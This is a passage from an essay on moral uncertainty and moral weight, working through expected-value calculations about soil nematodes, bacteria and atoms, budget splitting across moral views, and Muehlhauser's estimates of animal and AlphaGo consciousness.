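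The cutoff method also assumes that vagueness follows the rules of probability. Simon notes that the philosopher Stephen Schiffer has denied this. Suppose a man is halfway to being bald and halfway to being thin. If the two cutoffs are independent, the chance that he is both is only 25%, although it seems at least as natural to say that he is halfway to being both. And if there is no hidden cutoff, it is unclear what the 10% is a probability of. The illusionist in the discussion treated it as moral uncertainty about which precise version of the criterion to adopt. That makes sense for someone who is unsure what they would value after more thought, but less sense for someone who has thought enough and still finds the case borderline.

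### Worms against people

Van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues (2019), in *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*, used 6,759 soil samples to estimate that the top 15 centimeters of the world's soils contain $4.4 \times 10^{20}$ nematodes, give or take $0.64 \times 10^{20}$. That is about 55 billion for each of the 8 billion people alive.

Let *w* be the value of one nematode, if nematodes count, as a fraction of the value of one human. With a 10% probability that they count, nematodes outweigh humans in expectation if

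$$0.1 \times (4.4 \times 10^{20}) \times w > 8 \times 10^{9}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad w > 1.8 \times 10^{-10}.$$

So nematodes matter more in total than humanity unless it takes at least 5.5 billion of them to equal one person. Weighting by number of neurons makes a nematode worth about $3.5 \times 10^{-9}$ of a human. Nematodes are then worth 19 times as much as humanity, after allowing for the 90% chance that they are worth nothing. If we weight by the square of the number of neurons instead, all the nematodes in the soil together are worth about as much as 540 people. The choice of weighting affects the result far more than the uncertainty in the worm count does.

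Even if nematodes did outweigh humans in total, a charity shouldn't necessarily spend its money on them. The choice depends on how much good a dollar does, and nobody knows whether a typical nematode's life is good or bad, or how to improve it.

The same reasoning favors even simpler systems. If the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, anything with a degree above zero has some probability of exceeding it. On some accounts of belief, even an electron's response to an electric field might count to a tiny degree. In the following table, the numbers of bacteria and atoms are rough, and their probabilities are invented for illustration.

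| System | Number | Probability of counting | Expected number that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | $8 \times 10^{9}$ | 1 | $8 \times 10^{9}$ |
| Soil nematodes | $4.4 \times 10^{20}$ | $10^{-1}$ | $4.4 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Bacteria | $10^{30}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{24}$ |
| Atoms in the Earth | $10^{50}$ | $10^{-20}$ | $10^{30}$ |

If we multiply the worth of each system by the number of such systems, bacteria outweigh nematodes unless each bacterium is worth less than about 1/23,000 of a nematode, and atoms outweigh bacteria unless each atom is worth less than a millionth of a bacterium. Someone using this method can avoid these results by giving everything below a certain degree a probability of exactly zero, or by weighting systems by their neurons, which bacteria don't have. But both options draw a sharp line near the bottom of the scale, and the method was supposed to help people who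 couldn't draw one.

### Splitting the budget

The illusionist in the discussion suggested dividing resources among moral views in proportion to one's confidence in them, rather than multiplying. A foundation with $100 million and equal confidence in every cutoff from 0 to 1 would divide the money as follows, using the probabilities in the table.

| Cutoff | Simplest systems that count | Share of the budget |
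|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | Something more complex than a nematode | $90 million |
| Between $10^{-6}$ and 0.1 | Nematodes | Just under $10 million |
| Between $10^{-20}$ and $10^{-6}$ | Bacteria | $100 |
| Below $10^{-20}$ | Atoms | A trillionth of a dollar |

Suppose instead that the foundation multiplied each view's plausibility by the number of beings it includes. If a dollar could help the same fraction of any group in the earlier table, and everything that counts mattered equally, the foundation would spend the whole $100 million on atoms. Splitting the budget among views prevents this because each view's share depends on how plausible it is, regardless of how many beings it includes.

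The nematodes might get less than $10 million, because each view's share would go to whatever matters most on that view, which might not be nematodes. The illusionist gave little weight to views on which nematodes matter but randomly moving particles don't. If nine-tenths of the views that include nematodes also include such particles, and particles matter most on those views, only about $1 million would be left for nematodes.

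A more flexible version is a moral parliament, in which each view has imaginary delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, and the delegates can bargain. If the nematodes' delegates see nothing useful to fund this year, they could give up their money in return for the foundation's promise not to fund any project that would greatly change the number of nematodes until somebody knows whether that would be good or bad.

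Open Philanthropy, for which Muehlhauser wrote his report, was already dividing its giving among different worldviews. Muehlhauser had hoped to find a good reason to draw a line among animals with nervous systems, for instance between those with and without a cortex, but he didn't. This was a large part of why the organization began to look for grants that would help fish. People kill far more fish than chickens, and some ways of helping fish seemed relatively cheap. Muehlhauser acknowledged that later work on moral weight might undermine the decision.

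### Made-up probabilities

All of these calculations need numbers that nobody can measure. In his 2017 report, Muehlhauser gave two probabilities for each of several kinds of animal and for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The first was that it is conscious, with "conscious" defined by human examples such as vivid emotions and dreams. The second was that it has consciousness of a sort he intuitively cares about morally.

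| System | Conscious | Conscious in a way he cares about |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | <5% | <5% |
| Gazami crabs | 7% | 20% |
| Fruit flies | 10% | 25% |
| Rainbow trout | 60% | 70% |
| Chickens | 70% | 80% |
| Cows | 75% | 80% |
| Chimpanzees | 85% | 90% |
| Humans | >99% | >99% |

He based these figures on his intuitions rather than a formula, then noticed that four things seemed to influence those intuitions: how distantly an animal is related to humans, how similar its brain is, how sophisticated its behavior seems, and how many neurons it has. He found it hard to justify going above 95% for any other species, or below 5% for any creature with at least roughly 100 times as many neurons as a nematode. He gave no figure for nematodes, but found it hard to imagine how their 302 neurons could support consciousness.

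Muehlhauser calls the numbers "made-up" and says he has little reason to think they are well calibrated. He defends them by arguing that people already treat rocks, fish and humans differently, so they are acting on something like probabilities whether or not they write them down. Writing them down also makes it easier for others to disagree. Even so, he was unsure whether anyone should act on his numbers. Waldhorn and other researchers at the think tank Rethink Priorities were similarly cautious. They published their views on which invertebrates are sentient as personal opinions, and the organization took no official position on explicit probabilities.

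An illusionist will find the second column easier to interpret than the first. Since Muehlhauser's moral judgments are predictions about his own values, his 70% for trout can mean he thinks he would probably end up caring about whatever goes on in a trout. That prediction could be right or wrong even if there is no hidden fact about whether trout are conscious.

Bad probability estimates affect the methods differently. Suppose a nematode that counts is worth a millionth of a human, and someone lowers the probability that nematodes count from 10% to 0.1%. Nematodes still outweigh humans 55 to 1 in expectation, so someone who multiplies probability by worth will reach the same verdict. Someone who splits a $100 million budget by probability will cut the share for views that include nematodes from $10 million to $100,000. The made-up probability has a large but limited influence on the split,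 but it barely affects the confident conclusion reached by multiplying, which is a reason to distrust that conclusion.

For trout, the numbers are less extreme. Muehlhauser imagines a fixed sum that could dramatically improve the lives of either 10,000 rainbow trout or 100 adult humans. Suppose we use his 70% and assume the improvements are equally large relative to each creature's normal life. Then the trout are the better choice if a trout that counts is worth more than 1/70 of a human, a figure people can at least argue sensibly about.

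### Comparing values across moral views

Multiplying also requires a common scale, and different moral views may not share one. Suppose someone thinks two views are equally likely, one on which a human is worth 10,000 nematodes and another on which a human is worth a trillion.

If they measure everything in humans, a nematode is worth $10^{-4}$ on the first view and $10^{-12}$ on the second. The average is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, so a human is worth 20,000 nematodes. If they measure everything in nematodes, a human is worth $10^{4}$ or $10^{12}$, which averages about 500 billion. There are 55 billion nematodes per person, so nematodes outweigh humanity on the first calculation but not on the second. The two calculations use the same beliefs and differ only in the unit.

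Using the human as the unit is reasonable if a human matters equally on both views, since we know our own pain and are unsure only about the worm's. But humans may matter for different reasons on a view that counts only creatures with elaborate self-models than on a view that counts anything that avoids harm, and it is hard to say what would make the two amounts equal. Splitting the budget avoids this comparison, because options are ranked only within each view.

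The main complaint about splitting is that it lets people avoid the question. Someone who gives a tenth of their budget to views that include nematodes still hasn't said whether nematodes count. Up to nine-tenths of the money may go to something less important if nematodes count, and up to a tenth may be wasted if they don't. The shares also depend on the same made-up probabilities, and some decisions can't be split, such as whether a regulator approves a pesticide that kills nematodes.

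This complaint is strongest if there is a fact about whether nematodes count, because splitting the budget could then become an excuse not to look for that fact. For a strong illusionist, there may be nothing more to find once the worm's nervous system is fully understood. Someone still torn between criteria can then treat a split budget as a compromise among their own values, but they still have to decide how much weight to give each criterion. The regulator needs a further rule, because a bargain among views can settle the pesticide decision only if there is something else to trade for it.
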